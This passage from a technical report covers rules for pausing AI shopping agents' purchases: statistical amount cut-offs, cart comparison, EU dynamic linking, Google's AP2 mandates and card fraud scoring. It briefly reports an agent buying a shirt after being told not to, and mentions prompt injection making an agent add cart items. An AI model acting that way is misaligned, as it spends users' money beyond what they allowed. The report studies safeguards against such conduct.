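Credit limits cap real purchases, so no user's standard deviation is infinite. The Japanese receipts also combine many shoppers' purchases, which can make the tail heavier than any one person's. But a few hundred purchases may still be far too few for a stable estimate of a user's standard deviation.

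The log rule works better. Suppose the invented shopper's purchases above $115, the top 10%, followed a power law instead. With an exponent of 2.5, the $643 cut-off would pause 0.14% of purchases, almost the same as before. With an exponent of 2, it would pause 0.32%, or about 0.8 purchases a year.

### Choosing the false-alarm rate first

With the rules so far, the designer picks a multiplier and then has to work out how often the rule fires. *Extreme value methods* let the designer choose the false-alarm rate first and calculate the cut-off from it. They rely on a mathematical result that the tails of many different distributions have similar shapes, so the program only needs to model the tail.

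The common version is called *peaks over threshold*, and *FourStat* (2026) describes how it derives a cut-off from a false-alarm probability that the user specifies. The program picks a starting amount u, takes the N purchases above it out of n in the history, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. For a chosen false-alarm rate q, the cut-off is:

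u + (σ/ξ) × [(q·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

For the invented shopper, suppose u is $115, so that 24 of 240 purchases exceed it, and the fit gives ξ = 0.4 and σ = $46. That corresponds to a power law with exponent 2.5. The formula then gives about $730 for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and about $290 for 1 in 100.

There are too few large purchases to estimate ξ precisely. With 24 of them, the typical error is about 0.29, which is too large to distinguish 0.4 from 0.5. With ξ = 0.5 (an exponent of 2) and σ = $57.50, the cut-off for 1 in 1,000 rises from $730 to $1,150.

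Common settings require even more data. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) uses the 98th percentile as its starting threshold and follows a recommendation to use false-alarm rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Only about five of the shopper's purchases a year exceed that percentile. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the same starting threshold for spacecraft data and requires at least 30 values above it, which would take the shopper more than six years to collect. A lower threshold provides more values, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that it also includes ordinary values that bias the fit.

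*Conformal p-values* can be calculated without fitting a curve. The program counts the past purchases that were at least as large as the new one, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of past purchases. It pauses the purchase if the result is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. With 240 past purchases and a rate of 1%, it pauses anything larger than the second-largest past purchase, which happens 2/241, or 0.83%, of the time. The "largest ever" rule is the strictest version possible, since no p-value can be lower than 1/241. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 past purchases, about four years of this shopper's history.

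The method works for any distribution of amounts, but it assumes that the wanted purchases are equally likely to occur in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the usual stronger assumption that they are independent draws from the same distribution. Extreme value methods also need the tail of the distribution to stay the same or change in a way that the program can correct for. Both assumptions fail when a user is furnishing a flat.

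The promised false-alarm rate is also an average over many possible spending histories. A user whose largest purchase last year happened to be small will get more false alarms than promised, at least until a new record replaces the old one. Under the "largest ever" rule with 240 past purchases, the average chance of a pause is 0.4%, but about one user in twenty starts with a chance above 1.2%. Bates, Candès and colleagues developed stronger guarantees that hold for a particular history, along with a confidence bound on the false-alarm rate of any outlier rule, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021).

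None of this controls precision, the share of pauses that are bad purchases. Some conformal methods control the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) aims to bound the actual share as well as its average. These methods test many cases together, so they suit a wallet company reviewing a day's purchases better than an agent waiting to pay for one.

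### Short histories and similar users

Cut-offs are least reliable for new users. If a wallet applies the log rule after only ten purchases, the average false-alarm rate is about 0.9%, seven times the intended 0.13%, because the mean and standard deviation of the log amounts are both uncertain estimates. The wallet can correct for this by raising the standard-deviation multiplier from 3 to about 4.3. But if those ten purchases happened to match the shopper's true median and spread, the cut-off would then be about $2,300, which is too high to catch much.

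The "largest ever" rule pauses too many purchases at first. It would pause about six of the shopper's first 240 purchases, including three of the first ten. The mean-based rule can miss large purchases if the program adds the new purchase to the baseline before testing it. No value in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the mean, so with ten purchases the maximum is 2.85, and even a $50,000 order would pass.

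When a user has made few purchases, a wallet can use data from similar users. One standard approach averages the user's typical log amount with the group's, and gives the user's history more weight as it grows. If typical log amounts differ between similar users with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each user's own log amounts have a standard deviation of 1, the user's history should get a weight of n/(n + 4) after n purchases. That weight is 50% after four purchases and 90% after 36.

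Suppose a new user's first four purchases centre on $80, while similar users' purchases centre on $32. The weighted estimate is √(80 × 32), or about $51, and the log rule's cut-off is about $1,020. The cut-off would be $1,600 using only the user's own purchases and $643 using only the group's. The weighted result depends on choosing a suitable group. A wealthy user placed in a thrifty group would get unnecessary approval requests for the first few weeks.

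Other customers' data may be a safer guide to the shape of a user's tail than to the user's typical amount. In Mizuno's data, average spending was ¥438 for children and ¥566 for adults, and it ranged from ¥400 in the morning to ¥750 around midnight. But the tail's exponent stayed at about 2.5 across times of day, store locations, and the age groups with enough data. If that holds beyond convenience stores, a wallet could estimate the tail from all its customers' purchases and only the typical amount from the user's own.

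### Separate baselines and seasonal peaks

Typical amounts also differ between kinds of merchant. Danmarks Nationalbank (2026) notes in *The average card payment is kr. 273* that payments to airlines and clothing shops are typically above that average, while those in supermarkets and pharmacies are much lower. With a single baseline for all merchants, a $200 grocery order and a $200 flight would look equally unusual.

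Suppose the invented shopper's grocery orders have a median of $25 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, while electronics orders have a median of $150 and a log standard deviation of 0.8. A $200 grocery order is 1.8 log standard deviations above the median on the overall baseline, so the log rule allows it, but 4.2 above on the grocery baseline, so the rule pauses it. A $900 laptop is 3.3 above the median on the overall baseline, where the rule pauses it, and 2.2 above on the electronics baseline, where the rule allows it.

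Separate baselines for each category make the pauses fall on amounts that are unusual for what the user is buying. They don't reduce the total number of false alarms if the log rule uses the same multiplier everywhere, because it then pauses 0.13% of wanted purchases in each category. They also leave a shorter history in each category, and a shopper who buys electronics six times a year won't have a reliable electronics baseline for years.

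The amount to expect also depends on the time since the last purchase in the same category. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* points out that a long gap between purchases may mean the customer hasn't been to a supermarket for a while, so the next purchase is likely to be large. A wallet could therefore allow a larger grocery order three weeks after the last one than three days after it.

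Seasonal peaks are harder to quantify. The Federal Reserve's diary survey runs in October to limit seasonal effects, so it provides little information about December. Suppose the invented shopper makes 40 purchases in December instead of the usual 20, and each costs twice as much. The median-based rule, with a $117 cut-off, would pause about 11 of them, compared with 2 in a normal month. The mean-based rule would pause about 3, and the log rule about 0.4.

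Adapting to recent purchases doesn't necessarily solve this. The spacecraft method limits changes in its cut-off to 5% per update to prevent sudden swings, so a wallet that copied it and updated weekly would take about 14 weeks to double the cut-off. By then the shopper would be spending normal amounts again. Comparing with the previous December works better, but it requires more than a year of history and is less effective if the program gives older purchases less weight. Raising everyone's cut-off each December is simpler, but it also makes larger bad purchases more likely to get through.

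### Bad purchases of ordinary size

Amount rules can only catch bad purchases that are unusually large, and the evidence is mixed on whether fraudulent payments are. Zanin and colleagues found that payments marked as illicit at BBVA tended to be larger than legitimate ones. But the bank's fraud software marked them, so the pattern may partly reflect the software's criteria. *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance* (2024) examined a card dataset in which fraudulent payments clustered at low amounts, while some legitimate ones exceeded 25,000. The study suggests that fraudsters may keep amounts low to avoid scrutiny. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) includes a category of suspicious card called "Penny Hunter", which makes mostly small payments in a synchronised pattern.

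An agent can make a mistake at an ordinary price, such as buying shoes in the wrong size. A bad $90 purchase by the invented shopper's agent would be only about one log standard deviation above the median, and none of the rules in the table would pause it. To catch it, the wallet would need a cut-off below $90, which would also pause about 15% of the purchases the shopper wanted, or 36 a year.

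## Sudden changes to the cart or price before payment

A cart comparison checks the purchase against what the user asked for or last saw, so it works without a spending history. It can catch mistakes that rules based on past spending miss, such as shoes in the wrong size.

### How the comparison works

The program first stores a *reference*, either the user's instruction or the last cart the user saw. The instruction is better for catching the agent's own mistakes. If the user asked for size 9 and the agent chose size 8 from the start, every version of the cart shows size 8, so comparing versions won't catch the mistake.

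Code can't check an instruction until someone turns it into precise limits. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, and buys one anyway. The agent's provider doesn't share the ban on buying, so the retailer sees only a valid access token. Luitel suggests that the provider convert the request into limits that other companies can enforce, and that the user approve them before the agent starts.

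A cart the user has seen is a more precise reference, but the program must not replace it with a new cart without the user's approval. If each new cart became the reference, three 9% increases in a row would each stay under a 10% limit but raise a $60 cart to $77.70.

Next, the program fetches the final cart from the merchant, since the agent's description of it may be wrong. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases by agents, provides the cart in machine-readable form. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent's platform must verify the signature before showing the cart to the user. The cart expires after six hours unless the merchant sets another time, so an agent that waits overnight for an answer may have to fetch and compare the cart again. At shops without such a standard, the program must read the checkout page.

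The program then compares the two carts field by field, with a separate tolerance for each. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Possible tolerance | Innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10% more, but at least $2 and at most $10 | Weighed goods |
| Items | Similar products only | The shop has run out |
| Quantities | No increase | The shop sells a different pack size |
| Seller | None | Another marketplace seller has stock |
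| Delivery address | Spelling and formatting only | The merchant standardises addresses |
| Return terms | No shorter period and no new fee | The item is on clearance |
| Recurring charges | None | The user asked for a subscription |

The dollar limits on the total matter because a percentage alone works badly for very small and very large orders. A 10% limit allows a change of only 80 cents on an $8 order, but it allows $90 on a $900 laptop, which is enough for an unwanted warranty to go unnoticed.

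A lower total can also be a problem, because the agent may have dropped an item or chosen a worse one. Only a comparison of the items would show this.

### A $60 grocery order

Suppose the user approves a $60 grocery cart, and the program's only rule is to pause if the total rises more than 10%, to above $66. The shop runs out of one olive oil and substitutes another that costs $7 more. The total rises to $67, so the program asks the user to approve a change they would have accepted.

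Now suppose the shop has the original oil, but the cart gains a $1 trial of a delivery membership that renews at $39 a month. The total is $61, so the purchase goes through. If the trial lasts a month and the user doesn't notice it, the membership costs $430 in the first year.

Changing the percentage can't fix both errors. A 15% tolerance would allow the olive oil, but even a 2% tolerance would let the trial through. The program needs a separate rule that pauses the purchase for any recurring charge that wasn't in the reference. To apply this rule, the program has to find the renewal terms, which may be only in the small print. UCP's main list of cart fields has no separate entry for them, although it requires links to legal terms.

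Suppose, again with invented figures, that an order has 20 items at $3 each, all sold by weight, and that each price has a standard deviation of 10%. The differences mostly cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only $1.34. Weighing alone would almost never add $6 and set off a false alarm under the 10% rule.

Substitutions have a larger effect. Suppose each item has a 10% chance of being out of stock, and each replacement changes the price by an amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of $2. Weighing and substitutions together would then push about 3% of orders above $66, so a household that orders every week would get one or two false alarms a year.

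### Tax, shipping, currency and hotel holds

Many price changes happen because the merchant learns more about the buyer. UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) lists price, currency, tax and shipping among the things a merchant can base on provisional information about the buyer, and the final address may change any of them. One of UCP's sample carts has two $25 items and $4 of tax. If the program compared the total with the $50 list price and had a 10% tolerance, tax would use up $4 of the $5 allowed and leave $1 for shipping. The program can avoid this by setting its reference price after the merchant has the delivery address, or by comparing the price of the goods separately from tax and shipping.

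Currency needs its own check because a program that compares only numbers would treat $60 and €60 as the same price. In UCP, the merchant chooses the currency based partly on the buyer's internet location. An agent running on a server abroad could therefore get its first quote in one currency and the final cart in another.

A simple program can mistake a hotel hold for a price increase. Suppose two nights cost $360 and the hotel reserves $460 on the card to cover extras. If the program compares the hold with the room price, it will calculate a 28% rise. The program should show the user both figures and store them separately, so that it can check the final bill after the stay.

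### European dynamic linking

European law requires a strict form of this comparison. When an online payment needs strong customer authentication (proof of identity with two independent factors), the authentication must apply to one amount and one payee. If the amount or payee changes, the authentication code becomes invalid. This requirement is called *dynamic linking*.

*Dynamic linking*, a European Banking Authority (EBA) answer to a question about these rules, covers final amounts that differ from the authenticated one. If the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match it. If it isn't known and a card payment ends up higher than the payer agreed to, the payer's bank must authenticate the payer again for the new amount or decline the payment. If the final amount is equal or lower, the payment can go through.

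The European Banking Federation, which asked the question, wanted more room for increases. It pointed out that a supermarket may pick an order at 4 a.m., long after the customer has logged off, so a second authentication could delay or prevent the order. It argued that customers who had agreed to a variable amount were already protected, because they can claim a refund if the final amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. DIGITALEUROPE's *paper on dynamic linking* (2020) made much the same argument for the technology industry. The refund argument is probably weaker for purchases by agents, because a user who never saw the cart may have no clear expectation of the price.

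The EBA's answer still allows a tolerance if the payer agrees to it beforehand. In the grocery example, if the user authenticated exactly $60, about half of orders would exceed that amount and need a second authentication. If the user authenticated a maximum of $66, only about 3% would. The same rule applies whether or not the bank reserves the money.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a fixed tolerance instead. According to CMS Law-Now (2021), the proposal would let the final amount exceed the authorised amount by up to 20% without new authentication, and the regulator expected businesses to tell customers this could happen. The olive oil substitution would not need new authentication, since the limit on a $60 order would be $72. The Emerging Payments Association, an industry group, called the 20% figure "seemingly an arbitrary number".

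Dynamic linking doesn't cover the contents of the cart. If the merchant replaces a $15 item with a different $15 item, sends the order to a new address or shortens the return period, the amount and payee stay the same. Adding the $1 trial after authentication would require a new authentication, because the total would rise from $60 to $61. But the rules only require the bank to tell the user the new amount and the payee, so the user could approve $61 without learning about the $39 renewals.

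An agent that splits a shopping list among several shops may have even more freedom. According to EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the authentication for a batch of payments applies to the total and the specified payees. The agent could apparently spend $5 more at one shop and $5 less at another without a new authentication.

### Google's open and closed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) compares much more of the cart. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the wallet, card network and payment processor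 what the agent may pay.

A mandate is *closed* when it applies to only one cart. If the user is present, they see the final cart and approve closed mandates for it. These mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed cart. Changing anything in the signed cart changes the hash, so the agent needs a new approval even if the price rises by a cent. A change to the return terms requires a new approval only if the merchant includes those terms in the signed cart, as AP2's sample does with "30-day returns".

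If the user will be away, they approve *open* mandates, which set limits on a future cart. When the agent later finds a cart, it signs closed mandates for it and sends both the open and closed mandates. The merchant checks the cart against the user's limits, while the wallet and, where relevant, the card network check the payment. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks, so they still work if a prompt injection makes the agent add an item.

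AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the cart, the allowed merchants and the acceptable items with their quantities. The item check is exact. If the user asks for one pair of red or blue shoes and one pair of socks, a cart fails if it contains both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks. A grocery shopper would therefore have to list every acceptable substitute in advance.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the amount, currency, payee, payment method and date, as well as a total budget for repeated purchases. In its sample, the user allows up to $200 for shoes that cost $199. The limit applies to the whole payment, which leaves only $1 for tax and shipping. An 8% tax would bring the total to $214.92, and the payment would fail.

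None of these limits covers the delivery address, the return terms or a subscription's renewals. AP2 has a recurrence limit, but it restricts how often the agent can reuse the mandate, not how often a merchant can charge the user. The item check would reject the $1 trial if it were a separate item, but the limits in the specification would not catch a renewal that the merchant attached to an item the user had allowed.

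AP2's *Agent Authorization* treats a purchase that the mandate doesn't allow as a terminal error, so the payment fails, much as it would under a cap. The agent could then ask the user for a new mandate and try again, but the error doesn't automatically trigger that request.

AP2 has a different error, "unresolved_constraint", for a limit the checker doesn't recognise or can't verify. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that the merchant or wallet can use this error to bring the user back to approve the final cart. Suppose the user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. AP2 has no standard limit for "near the main stage", so a developer would have to create one. If the ticket seller's software didn't recognise that limit, it would return the error, and the agent could then ask the user to approve the seats.

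The table shows what happens to a purchase when the cart changes. The last column applies if the user has set every limit AP2 offers for that kind of change.

| Change or problem | If the user approved the exact cart | If the user approved limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises but stays below the maximum | New approval needed | Purchase continues |
| The total exceeds the maximum | New approval needed | Payment fails |
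| The cart gains an unlisted item or the wrong quantity | New approval needed | Payment fails |
| The merchant or currency is not allowed | New approval needed | Payment fails |
| The address, return terms or renewals change | New approval needed if the signed cart includes them | Purchase continues |
| The merchant or wallet can't check a limit | Does not apply | User may be asked to approve the final cart |

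Developers could fill the gaps by creating limits such as "no recurring charges" or "deliver only to my home". At first, this would cause many false alarms, because merchants that didn't recognise the new limit would have to return the error even for harmless carts. The specification also doesn't require the agent to turn to the user after this error, though it allows it to.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant can also require the user to return and confirm a request that the merchant isn't sure it can meet, perhaps because the user didn't name a specific product.

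Card issuers may eventually be able to make these comparisons too. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was developing a way for companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do. An issuer with that information could notice that a $140 gift card doesn't match a request for $140 headphones.

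## How card fraud scoring combines weak signals

Each trigger described so far tests one property of a purchase and can stop the purchase on its own. Card companies' fraud scores combine many signals, so a signal too common to justify a pause can still raise the score.

### From the card request to a decision

Suppose an electronics shop that the invented shopper has never used charges their card $300. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a payment company would process the charge. The request starts with a few raw fields, such as the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. Some banks keep much more. Adams, Hand and colleagues, in Expert Update's *Special Issue on the 2nd UK KDD Workshop* (2006), mention a bank whose authorisation records each had up to 76 fields, including free text.

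The program then computes *features*, which are numbers that describe the payment or compare it with the cardholder's history. The values below are illustrative.

| Kind of feature | Example | Value for the $300 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Time since the last payment | 2 days |
| Frequency | Other payments in the past 24 hours | 0 |
| Amount | Multiple of the average payment | 5.7 |
| Merchant | Earlier payments to this shop | 0 |
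| Time | Share of past payments made at this hour | 4% |
| Place | Country of the previous payment | Same |

A shop can also be new to the whole system and so have no fraud record. The model in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses the fraud record of the merchant's category code as well as the merchant's own, so an unknown shop starts with the risk of its category. The model uses only 14 features and can compute them all in under a millisecond.

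Hand-written rules and a statistical model turn the features into a score. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a rule that assigns a score of 0.95 if the previous payment was on another continent less than an hour earlier. The model estimates the probability of fraud from all the features together. In their system, scoring happened after authorisation. Only basic card checks and simple blocking rules could refuse the payment, while a high score alerted investigators, who phoned the cardholder. To pause a purchase, a wallet has to calculate the score before authorisation.

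Stripe's fraud tool for merchants can block a payment based on its score. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, scores run from 0 to 100, with 65 and above being elevated risk and 75 and above the highest risk by default. Elevated-risk payments go through by default, though some merchants can send them to a review queue, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* lists extra verification of the payer as another possible response. This is the closest equivalent to an approval request, although it usually checks who is paying rather than whether they want the goods.

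Stripe is also moving away from a single cut-off for all merchants. In its *Radar risk settings*, the merchant chooses whether to favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and the software manages the blocking threshold.

For businesses that issue cards, Stripe provides a separate score from 0 to 99 and a label of "normal" or "high". It recommends testing the score on past payments, because a business might find that payments scoring above 20 are particularly risky even when the label is normal. A score of 20 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 20% chance of fraud.

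### A worked example

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and a model uses three signals. The shares of legitimate payments with a new merchant or an amount above $260 come from the invented shopper, and the other figures are made up.

| Signal | Share of legitimate payments | Share of fraudulent payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New merchant | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Amount above $260 | 1.8% | 18% | 10 |
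| New delivery address | 2% | 40% | 20 |

The model starts with odds of 1 to 999 and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal that is present. If a signal is absent, it multiplies by the share of frauds without the signal divided by the share of legitimate payments without it. For a familiar merchant, that is 40%/90%, or 0.44. (Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal contributes a fixed number of points.)

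If only the merchant is new, the odds are 1/999 × 6 × 0.835 × 0.612, or about 0.003. With a cut-off at a 10% chance of fraud, the results are:

| Signals present | Estimated chance of fraud | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | Allow |
| New merchant | 0.3% | Allow |
| New merchant and high amount | 3.5% | Allow |
| High amount and new address | 8.2% | Allow |
| New merchant and new address | 9.1% | Allow |
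| All three | 55% | Pause |

The 10% cut-off produces almost no false alarms, but it catches only 4.3% of frauds because few frauds have all three signals. Lowering it to 5% would also pause any payment with a new address and either of the other signals. This would catch 27% of frauds and pause 0.23% of legitimate payments, or about one false alarm every two years for the invented shopper. Pausing every purchase from a new merchant would catch 60% of frauds but raise 24 false alarms a year. To catch as many frauds with few false alarms, the score would need more or better signals.

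The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent among legitimate payments and among frauds. A wedding present bought from the couple's gift list could easily have all three signals, and the model would count them as three separate pieces of evidence of fraud even though they share one innocent cause. More complex models can learn such combinations if they have enough examples. The card request described earlier doesn't include a delivery address, so this score suits a wallet or merchant better than an issuer.

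### Learning with and without fraud labels

In a real model, *supervised* methods learn the ratios from past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) points out that these methods can only detect kinds of fraud that have happened before. *Unsupervised* methods don't need labels. They build a profile of normal behaviour and look for departures from it, much like the novelty and anomaly triggers in earlier sections.

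An unusual purchase is a stronger sign of fraud for some cardholders than for others. Bolton and Hand describe customers who practise "jam jarring", using one card only for petrol, for example, and another only for groceries. A purchase in an unfamiliar category on such a card is a much stronger signal than on a card its owner uses for everything. The same should be true of a card a user gives to an agent for a single task.

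*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) summarises two unsupervised methods that Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001. One of them, *break-point analysis*, looks for a sudden change within one account. It uses a t-test to compare the last four of 24 consecutive payments with the first 20. If the first 20 average $53 and the last four average $150, with a standard deviation of $69 in both groups, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence of a change, even if none of the four payments exceeded the $260 cut-off. But the method needs all four payments to detect the change, so it can't be used to pause the first one.

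*Peer-group analysis* compares an account with similar accounts. It uses 13 weeks of spending to find the peers, then checks over the next four weeks whether the account's spending has moved away from theirs. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2008) contrasts this method with profiles that use only the account's own past. In December, a rule based on the user's own history may flag Christmas shopping, but compared with peers, the user's spending doesn't stand out if theirs rises too. A wallet company could use this method across its customers, but an agent that sees only one user's purchases could not.

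Researchers also had to decide how much payment history to give a supervised model. Whitrow, Hand and colleagues (2009), in *Transaction aggregation as a strategy for credit card fraud detection*, considered it impractical to include every past payment, so they tested summaries of payments over a period. The summaries improved detection in many cases but not all, and the length of the period made a large difference. Summaries worked particularly well with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They also didn't require precise labels, which would help a wallet whose records show that something went wrong last week but not which purchase was at fault.

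Dal Pozzolo and colleagues showed that fraud labels arrive slowly and unevenly. Investigators label a few payments quickly, but the bank learns about most other frauds only when cardholders dispute them. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the system counts it as genuine.

The researchers tested their methods on more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One data set contained about 180,000 payments a day, so the system had to put the likeliest frauds at the top of its list. It did this better when the researchers trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the labels that arrived later, then averaged their scores, than when they trained a model on both kinds of label together. The model trained only on investigators' labels was good at choosing the top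 alerts but by far the worst at ranking payments overall, probably because it had learned only from cards that already looked suspicious.

### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

The newest systems learn many of their features from raw payment histories. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) describes a Visa model that combines customers' behaviour with signals from the payment network, such as response codes. It improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems Visa was using. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Visa trained the model on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next payment, using lognormal distributions for numerical values such as the amount. A model like this could act as a combined novelty and anomaly trigger by pausing purchases it had given a low probability.

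*CADENCE* also describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. PRAGMA's developers adapted the same underlying model to several tasks, including fraud detection and credit scoring.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) notes that a user with an ordinary payment history may be paying from a high-risk device or network location. Its model therefore combines payment history, the details of the current payment, and links between accounts, devices and other entities. Adapting an existing model to a new business improved the business metric by 34.5% compared with training the same design from scratch. This suggests that a new wallet would do better starting from a model trained elsewhere.

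People still review many of the alerts. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes the usual process, in which payments that score above a threshold go to an analyst, whose findings lead to new rules or training data. The paper proposes using language models to automate the investigation.

### A test with simulated purchasing agents

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) applied fraud scoring to purchases by agents. Ogunsusi, a fraud risk manager at American Express, started with a public set of 1,296,675 artificial card payments, of which 7,506 were fraudulent. The simulation assigned these payments to 1,422 agents, each with an identity, a trust level, a spending limit and a permitted scope, and included 12,317 attacks.

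Ogunsusi first measured how much each group of features helped. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate as 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate). A trigger with a precision of 20% and a catch rate of 75%, like the one in the report's first example, has an F1 score of 32%. Over ten runs, the average results were:

| Features | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Payment details only | 52.1% |
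| Payment details and behaviour | 67.5% |
| Payment details, behaviour and agent information | 69.5% |

The behavioural features included the amount compared with past spending, the time since the last payment, and the customer's history with the merchant and category. They accounted for most of the gain, which supports the use of a baseline. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the same type of model had an F1 score of 78.6% in a separate comparison on the same payments. That is higher than any result in the table, and Ogunsusi doesn't explain the difference.

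The second test combined the score with fixed checks on the agent's identity, limit and scope. The system could approve a payment, send it for review or reject it.

| Simulated attack | Detected | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payment outside the agent's scope | 100% | Rejected |
| Misuse of delegated spending authority | 100% | Rejected |
| Behaviour far from the agent's usual pattern | 99.8% | 97.8% sent for review |
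| Impersonation of a trusted agent | 99.7% | 83.5% sent for review |
| Legitimate agent under an attacker's control | 72.3% | 72.5% sent for review, 27.3% approved |

Across all payments in the final test, the system stopped or reviewed 65.1% of frauds and 1.03% of legitimate payments. The frauds it caught made up 82.7% of the total value of fraud. If the test included a fifth of the data set's frauds, as its size suggests, the frauds it caught averaged about $690 and those it approved about $270. Smaller frauds were therefore more likely to get through, which fits Ogunsusi's finding that the amount was the model's most important feature.

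The 1.03% may overstate the false alarms. The simulation has more attacks than the original data set has frauds, so some attacks probably fall on payments labelled legitimate. Unless Ogunsusi changed those labels, the figure includes some correctly stopped attacks as false alarms.

Synthetic attacks are useful for checking that a system enforces its rules and for comparing designs under identical conditions. They can't show how often real attacks happen or what share of them the system would catch. The 100% detection of scope violations is almost guaranteed, because the simulation puts a payment outside the agent's scope and the system checks for that. The detection rate for abnormal behaviour depends on how abnormal the simulation makes the behaviour.

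The result for compromised agents is more informative, since their credentials are valid and the system has to rely more on behaviour. But the 72.3% depends on how the simulated attackers spend money, and a real attacker could copy the user's habits. The simulated agents were also just labels and limits attached to artificial payments and didn't do any shopping, so the experiment provides no evidence about mistakes such as ordering the wrong size.

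### What a user's wallet can't copy

A card issuer can learn how much weight to give a new merchant from a very large number of confirmed frauds. Bolton and Hand cite an estimate of about 10 million frauds a year among 12 billion card transactions. The invented shopper's agent attempts only four bad purchases a year. If three of them are at new merchants, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 19% to 99%. Since 10% of wanted purchases are also at new merchants, new merchants could be anywhere from 2 to 10 times as common among bad purchases as among wanted ones. A single user's wallet would therefore need weights learned from other users' data or set by hand by a designer.

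Weights borrowed from a card issuer's fraud model reflect the issuer's definition of fraud. *FAA Framework* defines card fraud as the unauthorised use of funds. That doesn't cover a purchase the user authorised an agent to make but didn't want, such as the wrong headphones or a subscription hidden in the small print. If the user doesn't dispute a $20 mistake, a system like the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe will learn from it as an example of a genuine payment.

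Some signals may also mean something different when an agent is shopping. *FRAUDGUESS* flagged a card that had made 16 payments about a second apart at two small merchants. The bank's experts agreed that this was highly unusual but couldn't tell whether it was fraud. An agent working through a shopping list could produce the same pattern, so a weight learned for this signal from human shoppers might be far too high for agents.

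A wallet can ask the user directly whether they want a purchase. The answers are better labels for this purpose than fraud reports, but they cover only the purchases that the wallet paused, so a model trained on them alone could develop the same bias as the one trained only on investigators' labels. Returns and cancellations would add some information about the purchases that went through, but they are noisy labels because people also return things they wanted when they ordered them.

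## Fixed amount thresholds, approval matrices and split purchases

A fixed threshold needs no baseline, fraud labels or statistical model. Governments and companies have used such thresholds to control spending for decades, so auditors have had time to study how people get around them.

### Approval matrices

Organisations often combine several thresholds in an *approval matrix*, a table that lists the approver for each amount and type of spending. The one below is illustrative.

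| Amount | Office supplies | Software and subscriptions | Building work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | No approval | Team manager | Team manager |
| $501 to $5,000 | Team manager | Team manager and IT | Facilities manager |
| $5,001 to $50,000 | Department head | Department head and IT | Department head and finance |
| Above $50,000 | Finance chief | Finance chief and IT | Finance chief and chief executive |

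Under this matrix, an agent could order $400 of printer paper on its own but would need the team manager's approval for a $400 software subscription. Some companies want a second check on every payment. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of the finance chiefs surveyed said they required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

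The US government has a simpler matrix for employees who carry official purchase cards. *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, gives the 2014 limits as $3,000 for supplies, $2,500 for services and $2,000 for construction. Only an employee with special contracting authority could spend more. Each cardholder also has an approving official, who either approves purchases in advance or checks the statements and receipts afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019).

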